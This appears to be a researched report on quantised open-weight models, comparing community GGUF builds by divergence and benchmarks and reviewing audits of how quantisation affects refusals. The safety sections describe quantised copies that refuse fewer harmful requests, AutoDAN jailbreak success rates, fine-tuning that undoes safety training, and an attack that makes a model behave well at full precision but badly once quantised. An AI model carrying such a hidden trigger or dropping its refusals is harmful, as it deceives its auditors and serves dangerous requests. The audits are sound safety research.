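Many uploaders also use an importance matrix, which records how large the inputs to each weight are when the model processes sample text. Suppose scale A would leave two weights off by 0.04 and 0.01, and scale B by 0.01 and 0.05. Scale A has the smaller total squared error (0.0017 against 0.0026). But if the average squared input to the first weight is four times that to the second, the first weight's squared error counts four times as much, so scale B is better, with a weighted error of 0.0029 against 0.0065.

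The chat template can matter as much as the rounding. Unsloth found a fault in Qwen3.5's template that interfered with tool use in every uploader's builds, whatever their precision. An 8-bit build with the faulty template could therefore do worse at tool use than a 4-bit build with the corrected one.

### Different files with the same label

Unsloth measured three Q4_K_M builds of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, its own and those of two other uploaders, AesSedai and bartowski. AesSedai's build takes up 20.62 GiB and has an average KL divergence of 0.0096 from the original model. Unsloth's takes up 18.49 GiB and has twice the divergence, at 0.0192. The bartowski build takes up 19.77 GiB and has a divergence of 0.0182. AesSedai's build probably diverges least because it uses more bits for the weights outside the experts.

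Uploaders also replace files without changing the label, so copies of the same build downloaded at different times can differ noticeably. According to *Quantization Insights*, a personal benchmark site, Unsloth's UD-Q4_K_XL build mistakenly used MXFP4 for the attention tensors, and its score on ten coding tasks fell from 10 to 8. Unsloth corrected this on 27 February 2026, then changed its method again on 5 March. The second change enlarged the file for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 19.2 to 20.7 GB and reduced its worst single-token divergence from 5.9 to 2.9.

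Replacing a build also makes earlier test results hard to check. Migdał tested several Unsloth builds in August 2026 for *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*. Unsloth replaced most of them on 19 August, so nobody can now download the exact files behind most of his results.

The sample data used to calibrate a conversion can change a model's answers. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested this on image classifiers that several programs had converted to 8 bits. The conversions that preserved accuracy still changed 2.4–4.1% of the decisions. Two conversions with the same settings, but calibrated on different sets of 256 images, disagreed about as often. Image classifiers are much simpler than language models, so the percentages may not carry over, but two GGUF builds could also give different answers if their importance matrices come from different texts.

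Labels are more reliable at 8 bits. *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, from localbench, a newsletter that tests community builds, found that the Q8_0 files from all four uploaders were identical.

### KL divergence from 8 bits to 2

The table shows some of Unsloth's measurements for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is about 65 GiB in bf16. The original model's perplexity is about 6.534, according to AesSedai's figures. The last column gives the divergence that only one token in a thousand exceeds.

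| Build | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | Average KL | KL exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth Q8_K_XL | 36.04 | 6.535 | 0.0026 | 0.10 |
| Unsloth Q6_K_XL | 28.22 | 6.539 | 0.0041 | 0.14 |
| AesSedai Q5_K_M | 24.45 | 6.536 | 0.0058 | 0.21 |
| bartowski Q5_K_M | 23.11 | 6.583 | 0.0106 | 0.35 |
| AesSedai Q4_K_M | 20.62 | 6.567 | 0.0096 | 0.32 |
| bartowski Q4_K_M | 19.77 | 6.610 | 0.0182 | 0.58 |
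| Unsloth Q4_K_M | 18.49 | 6.605 | 0.0192 | 0.55 |
| Unsloth Q3_K_M | 15.54 | 6.732 | 0.0324 | 0.97 |
| bartowski Q3_K_M | 14.95 | 6.772 | 0.0585 | 1.78 |
| Unsloth Q2_K_XL | 12.04 | 7.044 | 0.0970 | 2.91 |
| bartowski Q2_K_L | 11.98 | 7.550 | 0.1559 | 3.81 |
| bartowski IQ2_XXS | 8.15 | 9.343 | 0.3457 | 6.06 |

(Unsloth labels the sizes GB, but they must be GiB. AesSedai lists each of its four files in Unsloth's table as exactly 0.83 GiB larger, having since added the layers that draft several tokens at once.)

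Divergence rises slowly as precision falls to about 4 bits, and much faster below that. At a small share of tokens, it is also far above the average. If the original gives the next token a probability close to 100%, a divergence of 0.58 means that the copy gives that token only about 56%. At 3.81, the copy gives it about 2%. If the rates for the test text apply, an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would contain about 20 tokens beyond these levels.

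Unsloth is ranking its own files against its rivals', but its measurements of AesSedai's builds closely match AesSedai's own. AesSedai's figures for the same labels are slightly worse, at 0.0099 for Q4_K_M (Unsloth reports 0.0096) and 0.0620 for IQ3_S (Unsloth reports 0.0613).

The choice of test text is a bigger problem. Most uploaders measure divergence on 512-token passages from Wikipedia. A build does better on this test if its importance matrix also comes from short Wikipedia passages, even if its users mostly want help with code. Unsloth cites tests of MiniMax-M2.5 by Benjamin Marie, who writes about running models cheaply. Unsloth's 2-bit build did better on coding and knowledge questions than AesSedai's 3-bit build, although its divergence was higher (0.355 against 0.244). Unsloth's page appears to have swapped the labels for divergence and perplexity, since perplexity cannot be below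 1.

localbench uses more realistic text. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* describes a test set of about 250,000 tokens from coding, chat, tool use, science, non-Latin scripts and documents of up to 30,000 tokens, all formatted with the model's chat template. Among 53 builds of Gemma 4 31B, neither Unsloth nor bartowski had the lowest divergence at every size, though eight of Unsloth's nine "Dynamic" builds were the best for their size.

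The differences between types of text were larger than many of the differences between builds. Even at Q8_0, which many users consider as good as the original, the average divergence was 0.466 on long documents and 0.222 on non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.078 on tool use and 0.069 on science. Results on long documents and non-Latin scripts also degraded fastest at lower precisions, which is a good reason to test a build separately before using it for long contracts or for Arabic.

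localbench measures how well each build predicts the prompt itself, including the user's own words, which the model never has to write in normal use. Its results therefore don't show that an 8-bit Gemma gives many wrong answers about long documents.

Software settings can add to the divergence. llama.cpp can save memory by rounding the KV cache, the stored attention data for earlier tokens, to 8 or 4 bits. localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache* reports tests of this on four models, with the weights left in bf16. Gemma was sensitive to the rounding but Qwen was not, and localbench rejects the common belief that an 8-bit cache is practically lossless. Two people running the same Gemma file can therefore get different answers if their cache settings differ.

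### Whether 4-bit builds are nearly lossless

The claim holds up fairly well for mixed-precision builds of recent Qwen models with at least 9 billion weights, on tests of science, knowledge, mathematics and code. It is much weaker for some other small models, for plain rounding, and for long documents.

The broadest independent evidence on community GGUF builds comes from Marie (2026), in *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method*. He tested builds of four Qwen3.5 models, with 9, 27, 35 and 397 billion weights, on 750 to 998 questions each and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer. He reports the relative increase in errors, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% is a 50% increase, because errors rise from 10 to 15 in a hundred. He treats changes of up to about 10% as noise, which for a model with 80% accuracy means a fall to 78%.

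Marie concludes that 4-bit builds are "very safe" overall. For the three smaller models, he advises against 2-bit builds and warns that 3 bits are not always enough. The largest model tolerated even a 2-bit build, Unsloth's IQ2_M. Losses also depended on the task. At 2 bits, scores on Math500, a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, stayed roughly stable, while scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge, fell clearly. A user who tests a 2-bit build only on simple maths could easily miss this loss of knowledge.

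The result does not extend to every model of similar size. *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, in Marie's newsletter The Kaitchup, notes that Llama 3.1 8B degrades noticeably at 4 bits, while Qwen2, released around the same time, is much more robust. It therefore warns against assuming Q4_K_M will always be fine. The small Gemma 4 E4B is another exception. In Counathe and colleagues' tests, a Q4_0 copy made with an importance matrix lost 10.5 points on procedures with long outputs, and a copy made with plain rounding lost 17.7.

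Many evaluations would not detect losses of this kind. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), for example, compares llama.cpp formats on Llama 3.1 8B using tests of school mathematics, common sense, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. None of these tests requires the model to read a long document or write thousands of tokens.

Migdał did test longer tasks. He ran Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose 89 tasks each require a series of commands, and allowed up to three hours per task. The 17 GB Q4_K_M build matched the 55 GB original. However, if each build attempted the tasks only once, chance alone could produce a difference of around 10 points, so a real loss of a few points would not show. The Q4_K_M build also came close to the original on GPQA Diamond. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, even a 2-bit build showed no loss.

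At 2 bits, the Terminal-Bench score fell noticeably, and the model wrote about a quarter more tokens on tasks that both versions solved. At 1 bit, GPQA Diamond scores dropped to around random guessing. More reasoning lowered them further, because the model more often used up its token limit and returned an empty answer.

The 1-bit failure shows that a build can agree with the original on most single tokens and still fail. Unsloth reports that its smallest build of this model picks the same most likely token as the original about 72% of the time, but the model can go wrong at any of the thousands of tokens in a long answer. Unsloth now also compares the first 32 tokens that each build writes in response to 300 prompts. Its 2-bit UD-Q2_K_XL build matched the original about 25% of the time, and a slightly smaller build less than 10%. Unsloth advises against using its 1-bit builds for tool use.

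Results for coding agents are less consistent. *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* (Schwartz, 2026) gives early results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in which the Q8_0 and Q5_K_M builds solved more tasks than the bf16 GGUF file. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model's coding. The bf16 file ran out of time on many more tasks, probably because it runs more slowly. But the version served with vLLM also ran out of time often, yet it solved the most tasks (46.0%). Speed therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, and the rest may be due to chance or to differences between vLLM and the program that ran the GGUF files. In Schwartz's earlier tests of a 2-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model, KL divergence did not reliably predict how well a build would perform as a coding agent.

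The expense and slowness of task tests help to explain why uploaders publish divergence figures much more often than task results. Migdał spent around $3,000 on rented chips to test one model, and Marie describes llama.cpp as very slow at handling hundreds of test questions at once.

### Changed answers behind stable scores

Rounding can change many of a model's answers while its score stays almost the same. Dutta and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models generally had fewer of these changes, or flips, than smaller ones, but even the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 changed between 3% and 8% of its answers at 4 bits. Easier tasks, on which the models scored higher, also had fewer flips.

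Later work supports this. Rababah and colleagues compared models with copies quantized to between 8 and 2 bits. *One Model, Two Precisions* reports that they found moderate quantization changed which questions a model got right, even when its accuracy looked intact.

This many changed answers would be easy to miss in the tests of community builds. Migdał gives scores and token counts for Qwen3.8 27B, but not the number of answers that changed. His results support the claim that the 4-bit build is about as capable as the original, but they do not show that it gives the same answers.

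Whether a changed answer matters depends on the use. Someone who wants help with science questions loses little if the build gets a few questions wrong that the original got right, and the reverse. But a company that has checked the original's answers to 200 specific customer questions would have to check the build's answers too, because some may differ.

Keeping only the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision does not prevent all changed outputs. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* restored one type of operation at a time to full precision and counted how many changed decisions this reversed. Restoring every rounded operation reversed at least 95.7% of them, but no single type reversed more than 61% on any model. If language models behave similarly, keeping the attention layers at 8 bits will reduce the number of changed answers in a GGUF build but not eliminate them.

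### Community builds compared with Google's QAT files

Google's QAT versions of Gemma allow a direct comparison between a developer's further training and an outsider's careful rounding. Unsloth used MMLU to test its own rounded versions of Google's original and QAT weights for Gemma 3 27B, along with Google's Q4_0 file. The bf16 original scored 71.5%.

| Build | Size (GiB) | From the original weights | From the QAT weights |
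|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth Q2_K_XL | 9.95 | 68.70% | 67.77% |
| Unsloth Q3_K_XL | 12.76 | 70.87% | 69.50% |
| Unsloth Q4_K_XL | 15.64 | 71.47% | 71.07% |
| Google Q4_0 | 16.05 | – | 70.64% |
| Unsloth Q6_K | 20.64 | 71.87% | 71.60% |
| Unsloth Q8_0 | 26.74 | 71.60% | 71.53% |

Unsloth's 4-bit build of the original weights scored 0.8 points higher than Google's QAT file and practically matched the bf16 model. Unsloth also says its build is 2 GB smaller, but seems to have compared its own file in GiB with Google's in GB. In the same units, the difference is about 0.4 GiB.

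The lead is small, and it comes from a company testing its own product. MMLU scores also depend on details of the test software. Unsloth found that accepting answer letters with or without a space in front raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.4 points, half the size of this lead. A faulty version of the test gave the same model 35% instead of about 68%. Unsloth used one implementation for all its builds, which makes the comparison fairer, but MMLU's short multiple-choice answers do not test long reasoning. For the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, Google's QAT file scored 67.07% against 67.15% for the original, so a third-party build had almost no lost accuracy to recover.

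3h4x compared two 4-bit builds of Gemma 4 12B on six tasks, including writing code, translating into Polish and finding a fact in a long log. Google's QAT file and a community Q4_K_M build both scored 4.5 out of 6. On the arithmetic task, both spent all 8,192 tokens on hidden reasoning without giving an answer, so that result reflects the token limit more than the rounding. 3h4x acknowledges that pass/fail tasks are too coarse to distinguish two good 4-bit builds, and that isolating the effect of QAT would require measuring perplexity or KL divergence.

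Google's file was also 27% faster on average, but not because of QAT. In a separate speed test, a Q4_0 build without QAT generated text 16% faster than the Q4_K_M build, because the Q4_0 format is smaller and simpler to unpack.

These tests and the Gemma 4 E4B results give little reason to prefer a QAT file on capability alone, unless the alternative is plain Q4_0 rounding. On E4B, Google's QAT file clearly beat plain Q4_0, but a third-party copy made with an importance matrix came within 0.4 points of Google's file on average.

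The QAT weights did worse than the original weights at every precision in the table, probably because Google had trained them for the Q4_0 grid and Unsloth rounded them to different grids. For Gemma 4, Unsloth offers only one GGUF file for each QAT model, at about 4 bits, because it found that higher precisions lowered accuracy. In its Gemma 3 results, however, the QAT weights scored slightly higher at 6 and 8 bits than at 4. If the Gemma 4 finding is right, a user who picks an 8-bit build of the QAT weights to preserve accuracy could get a larger file and a less accurate model.

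## Safety audits of quantised models

A quantised build can match the original model's scores in science and programming but refuse fewer dangerous requests. People who benchmark community builds rarely test for this. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who quantise an open model in several ways and give every copy the same harmful prompts.

### An audit of 51 builds

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a team that has checked the quality of a quantised model's answers can skip the safety tests. The audit covers 51 builds, including the baselines, of six models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Most of the models appear at seven GGUF levels, from 16 bits down to Q2_K, and 11 of the builds are 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ.

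Kadadekar measured quality on 735 prompts per build, using scores such as BERTScore, which rates how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. Another 468 prompts tested refusals, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

A build counts as a "hidden danger" if its quality is no more than 2 points below the baseline but its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. For example, if the baseline scores 80 for quality and refuses 90% of harmful requests, a build that scores 79 and refuses 75% meets the rule. A team that tested only quality would approve it. Nine builds met the rule, and a tenth missed it because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

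| Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
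| Mistral 7B, Q2_K (near miss) | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies are hidden dangers, meaning that they refuse harmful requests less often but show no matching loss of quality. The two copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B got worse on both measures, so an ordinary benchmark would have revealed a problem. Only the two copies of Qwen2.5 7B appear to have passed.

Refusal rates changed much less in the GGUF builds. At Q4_K_M, the format many people choose, no model's rate changed by more than 2.73 points, as scored by an AI judge. That figure should not be compared with the 68.18 in the table, which uses a separate measure that Kadadekar calls direct refusal. By the AI judge's scores, the largest changes were 56.82 points for AWQ and 51.36 for GPTQ, about twenty times as large as for Q4_K_M. In GGUF builds below 4 bits, the largest judged change rose to 8.18 points for Q3_K_S and 16.36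 for Q2_K.

Nearly all of these figures are multiples of 1/220, so the refusal rates probably come from 220 prompts, which would make 2.73 points equal to six prompts. More than six answers may have changed, since new refusals offset lost ones in the total. One of the six Q4_K_M builds also failed Kadadekar's wider checks, so Kadadekar does not treat the format as safe for every model.

Kadadekar also looked for quicker warning signs. Measurements inside the models were little help, because in every AWQ and GPTQ copy the pattern of activations associated with refusing stayed almost the same as in the original, even when the copy had largely stopped refusing. The wording of the refusals was more useful, because the dangerous copies had lost the original's stock opening phrases. A screen based on wording flagged all ten builds in the table and cleared 23 of the other 35. However, Kadadekar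 tuned the screen on these same builds, so it may do worse on others. The full safety run took only about 40 minutes of GPU time per build, so there is also little need for a shortcut.

### Possible causes other than rounding

The gap between Q4_K_M and the other two methods is surprisingly large, given that all three use between 4 and 5 bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ round differently, yet both raised Llama 3.2 1B's BERTScore by about 8 points and lowered its refusals by more than 60. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model's answers that much, so the two copies may share some other difference from the baseline.

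The software is one possible cause of the lower refusal rates. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, and the other copies in AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. The number of builds at each level implies that two of the models had no 16-bit baseline and were compared with a Q8_0 GGUF file instead. For at least those two, the software differed as well as the rounding. If the programs formatted the conversation differently, a model could refuse less often even with identical weights. Running the 16-bit models in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ copies would test this, but Kadadekar does not describe such a run.

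The calibration text may also affect how often the models refuse requests, and Kadadekar does not specify it. The results therefore apply to these AWQ and GPTQ files, and someone else's copies of the same models could refuse more or less often.

Errors by the AI judge are a less likely explanation. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9%, and all ten builds kept their classification. But no humans checked the labels, and results can depend heavily on the measure used. For Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M, a keyword rule and the AI judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. The Q3_K_S build of Llama 3.2 1B lost 13.64 points in the table but no more than 8.18 by the judge's count, below the 10-point limit.

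Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models with 13 billion weights or more. The tests also use single English prompts, so they do not cover a user who works towards a dangerous request over several turns. The results are still strong evidence against inferring safety from quality. Each pair of quality and safety measures was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others, so a good quality score did not reliably indicate even whether safety had improved or worsened.

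### Other audits

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found far less damage from AWQ and GPTQ than Kadadekar did. It tested Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on two English sets of harmful requests. With both methods, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model answers) changed by between −0.7 and +2.9 points. These models are mostly larger than Kadadekar's, which may explain part of the difference. Qwen2.5 7B, the only model in both studies, showed little damage in either.

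Larger losses appeared in other languages. GPTQ left Qwen2.5 7B's share of safe answers in English almost unchanged, at 87.0%, but lowered it from 81.3% to 74.5% in Korean and from 81.4% to 72.3% in Arabic. Some of this drop may come from nonsensical answers, which do not count as safe, rather than from harmful advice. A team that tests refusals only in English would miss the change.

The same study shows how automated scoring can go wrong. After quantisation with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, Gemma 7B produced only irrelevant text, but the classifiers for both English tests recorded a 100% attack success rate. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the problem and excluded that copy from their later analysis, but a less severe fault of this kind could easily be mistaken for a loss of refusals.

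*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) covers 24 combinations of model, method and precision. Its main test is 1,067 English questions selected because they are hard to answer safely. The table gives the percentage of answers that an AI judge rated safe. Human raters checked some of the answers, and the judge's ratings matched theirs 92% of the time.

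| Copy | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.06 | 84.82 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.50 | 83.13 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.25 | 76.38 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.44 | 79.48 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.03 | 77.88 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.25 | 70.10 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. A method's safety results on one model are therefore weak evidence of its effect on another. Llama also gave safer answers with AQLM at 2 bits than with QuIP# at 4 bits, so more bits did not guarantee safer answers.

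The measured loss also depended on how difficult the questions were. AWQ lowered Llama's score by 3.6 points on this set but by only 0.6 on XSafety, the easier collection from which Kharinaev and colleagues selected the questions. A test made up mostly of requests that the original model firmly refuses can miss a loss on borderline ones.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reviews a wider group of audits, including one of 66 quantised variants, and finds that whether quantisation improves or worsens safety varies between models and methods.

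That review also describes work by Egashira and colleagues on attacks in which someone prepares a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantised. Tests of the 16-bit checkpoint would not reveal such an attack, so anyone who quantises a model from an unknown publisher needs to test the quantised copy.

*Jagged Robustness* (2026) compared three quantised formats with bf16 on 300 samples, and found that quantisation affected results on a test of whether the model goes along with deceptive requests more than results on a refusal test.

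No comparable 2026 audit of much larger models appears to exist. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, Kharinaev and colleagues found that larger models behave more consistently across quantisation methods. That is mildly reassuring for users of a converted copy of a very large model such as Kimi K3, but the copy itself still needs testing.

### Safety quizzes and refusals

Some studies measure safety with SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, illegal activities and mental health. It tests whether a model can recognise the safe option, which is different from refusing a dangerous request.

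Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals had been deliberately removed. Human raters judged 37.0% of its answers unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original. On SafetyBench, both versions scored 73.9%.

Al Hakim and colleagues found the opposite in the same model. GPTQ lowered its SafetyBench score from 76.5% to 34.7% but raised its attack success rate on one of the English tests by only 0.6 points. Quantisation can therefore degrade either the score or the refusals without much change in the other, so SafetyBench scores are a poor guide to whether a copy still refuses harmful requests.

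### Whether quantisation-aware training weakens refusals more than PTQ

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude from earlier work that quantisation-aware training (QAT) tends to weaken safety, while the results for post-training quantisation (PTQ) are mixed. But the studies they cite use the term QAT for several different things, so the conclusion may not hold for every kind. If it did, it would be a reason to distrust models trained with QAT, such as gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking.

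*HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) tested Vicuna 13B, an older chat model, and copies quantised with AWQ and GPTQ on 56 harmful questions. Both methods are post-training quantisation (PTQ), so the study contains no quantisation-aware training (QAT), although the paper presents AWQ as an example of it. When asked directly, the original answered 19 of the questions, the AWQ copy 25 and the GPTQ copy 22. Jailbreaks written for the original worked less often on the copies. Those made with AutoDAN succeeded every time against the original, but only 71% of the time against the AWQ copy and 68% against the GPTQ copy. This is probably because the jailbreaks were closely fitted to the original's weights, since AutoDAN succeeded 93% of the time when aimed directly at the AWQ copy.

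Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, did test QAT. They quantised Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with four methods:

- AWQ, which involves no training.
- AQLM, a PTQ method that they combined with fine-tuning.
- LLM-QAT, which trains all the weights with the rounding in place.
- QLoRA, which rounds the model, freezes it and trains small additional matrices. Chen and colleagues classify it as QAT, but it is closer to fine-tuning a PTQ copy.

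Chen and colleagues used three kinds of data for the three methods that involve training. The harmless data came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The "obedience" data was 10 examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful but taught the model to follow every instruction. The harmful data was 10 dangerous requests with answers. They then measured the attack success rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Before quantisation, the rate was 0.3% for Llama 2 and 9.2% for Gemma.

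The table shows the rates after training, in per cent, with Llama 2 first and Gemma second. The quantised copies are all 4-bit.

| Model after training | Harmless data | Obedience data | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | not reported | 68.2 / 59.1 | 50.0 / 42.3 |
| AQLM | 18.5 / 25.3 | 75.5 / 69.9 | 77.4 / 55.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 / 20.7 | 82.9 / 68.4 | 71.2 / 52.9 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 / 39.4 | 83.4 / 68.6 | 85.3 / 61.3 |

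The last two columns mainly show that a few bad examples can undo a model's safety training. The unquantised 16-bit Llama 2 went from answering almost no harmful requests to answering half of them. QAT made Llama 2 somewhat less safe. With 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests answered reached 93.8% for LLM-QAT and 95.7% for QLoRA, but only 81.9% for AQLM and 80.3% for the 16-bit model. The gaps were smaller on Gemma, where QLoRA ended within one percentage point of the 16-bit model.

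The harmless data is more relevant to ordinary users, and the results with it do not support a general claim against QAT. LLM-QAT did slightly better than AQLM on both models. Under comparable conditions, AWQ's rate on Llama 2 was 17.4%, almost the same as LLM-QAT's. Chen and colleagues' main table gives AWQ 42.4%, but that figure comes from a harder test that tries many sampling settings, on which the 16-bit model scored between 18% and 30%. Chen and colleagues conclude that QAT generally preserves more safety than PTQ if the data is harmless, which is nearly the opposite of the claim others cite them for, although their QLoRA results do not fit that conclusion.

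Because a figure is missing from the first row, it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the rounding. Most of the increase probably came from the fine-tuning, since rounding to 8 bits usually changes a model very little, yet the rates for Llama 2 were almost as high at 8 bits as at 4 bits. They were 15.1% at 8 bits and 16.9% at 4 bits with LLM-QAT, and 41.7% and 42.3% with QLoRA. As Al Hakim and colleagues note, other researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even in full-precision models.

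The amount of training is also unclear. Chen and colleagues describe the harmless data as 10 conversations in one place, but elsewhere refer to a full pass through UltraChat_200k, a far larger set. They also tested the fine-tuned copies with a system prompt that required the model to always carry out the user's instructions. The rates could be lower under an ordinary system prompt.

### How Q-resafe repairs a quantised model

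Chen and colleagues also propose a repair, which trains the quantised copy to prefer the original's answers to its own:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and to the quantised copy. Label the original's answer as preferred and the copy's answer as rejected.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient and ignoring the sign. This estimates how much the weight affects the model's answers. Select the highest-scoring 60% as "safety-critical", and repeat the selection every 1,000 training steps.
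3. Train small LoRA matrices to favour the preferred answers, but allow changes only to the selected weights.
4. Round the resulting changes to the copy's number format and add them to its weights.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training a model on pairs of answers. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln( Q(a) / Q₀(a) ) − ln( Q(b) / Q₀(b) ) ] )

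Here a is the original's answer and b is the copy's. Q is the probability the model now gives an answer, and Q₀ is the probability before the repair. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.01, controls how strongly the loss responds. At the start Q equals Q₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the original's answer more likely and its own earlier answer less likely. The repair needs no human labels, but it assumes that the original's answer is better.

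After this repair with harmless data, the 4-bit Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 1.8%, close to the original model's 0.3%. With 10 harmful examples in the data, the rate was 13.5%, compared with 71% to 85% for the unrepaired copies.

Most of the benefit seems to come from DPO rather than from selecting the weights. Ordinary DPO lowered the rate for the LLM-QAT copy from 16.9% to 1.5%, and Q-resafe lowered it to 1.6%. Selecting the weights does save time, as Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU-hours and ordinary DPO took 9.6. Selecting too few makes the repair much weaker. When Chen and colleagues updated only the top 20%, the rate was 13.9%.

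### Protecting refusals during rounding

Al Hakim and colleagues try to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. They compare how sensitive each weight is to harmful prompts and to ordinary text, and do the same for social bias. They keep the weights that matter most for safety and fairness in 16 bits and use AWQ to round the rest to 4.

Their main version keeps 60% of the weights in 16 bits, so it averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. That takes more memory than an 8-bit copy, and the 8-bit formats FP8 and LLM.int8() already stayed close to the original models in most of their tests. Keeping only 20% of the weights in 16 bits lowers the average to a more useful 6.4 bits. At that setting, Llama 3.1 8B answered 4.8% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 6.1% for the original, but its SafetyBench score fell by 2.7 points.

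Protecting weights from rounding should at best restore the original model's behaviour, so some of the gains are too large to come from that alone. In Korean, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers to 15.2% of the harmful requests, and the protected copy to 66.1%. The protected copy may be safer in Korean, but it is not a faithful copy, and a user would have to check whether it also refuses more harmless requests.

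Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, change how post-training quantisation (PTQ) prepares the weights for rounding. The usual methods are designed to keep the quantised copy's outputs close to those of the finished model. Theirs also pushes the copy's outputs away from those of the base model, the version before instruction and safety training, but only for the 500 tokens whose probabilities changed most during that training.

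For Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights and activations, the method scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for the best existing method and 62.6% for the 16-bit model. But the version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals scored as well on SafetyBench as the original, so this result does not show that the method preserves refusals. The method took about 26 minutes of computation for a 7-billion-weight model, four more than the existing method.

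### What this means for developers' own QAT

Chen and colleagues further trained finished chat models on a small amount of outside data, and their harmless dataset contained no safety examples. OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek instead applied quantisation-aware training (QAT) during post-training. When a developer teaches a model to refuse while the rounding is in place, the 4-bit model learns the refusals directly. Chen and colleagues' findings do not show that QAT weakens refusals in this case.

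Their repair also trains a quantised model, yet it restored nearly all of the lost refusals, so the type of training data seems to matter more than whether the rounding is in place during training. The LMSYS experiment with gpt-oss is consistent with this, since QAT preserved a newly trained change in refusals.

This does not establish how often a particular developer's model refuses. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's refusal results are far better evidence than an inference from Llama 2. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K2 Thinking includes no comparable results.

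Google's QAT for Gemma is closer to the situation in *Q-resafe*, because Google further trained finished models. However, Google's Gemma 3 copies and NVIDIA's distilled Nemotron copies were trained to match the original model's probabilities, which favoured keeping its refusals where the training text called for them. Neither company has published refusal tests that would confirm that the copies kept them.

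The findings apply most directly to organisations that fine-tune a quantised model on their own data. For example, a company that uses NVIDIA's QAT procedure to adapt gpt-oss to its customer service records would be doing much what Chen and colleagues did with LLM-QAT and harmless conversations. It may get a model that works well for customer service but also answers dangerous requests that OpenAI's version would refuse. Adding examples of refusals to the training data should help, but the company would still need to test the exported file.

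## Whether 4-bit rounding affects refusals differently from random noise

Safety audits of 4-bit copies have produced conflicting results. Kadadekar found that most AWQ and GPTQ copies of small models refused far fewer harmful requests, while other audits found little change or more refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested two possible explanations.

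Rounding to 4 bits changes almost every weight slightly, and many other sets of small changes have the same overall size. The effect on refusals may depend on the model, so that any change of that size would make one model comply more and another refuse more. The audits' results would then differ because they tested different models. Alternatively, the direction may depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors, in which case two 4-bit copies of the same model could shift in opposite ways.

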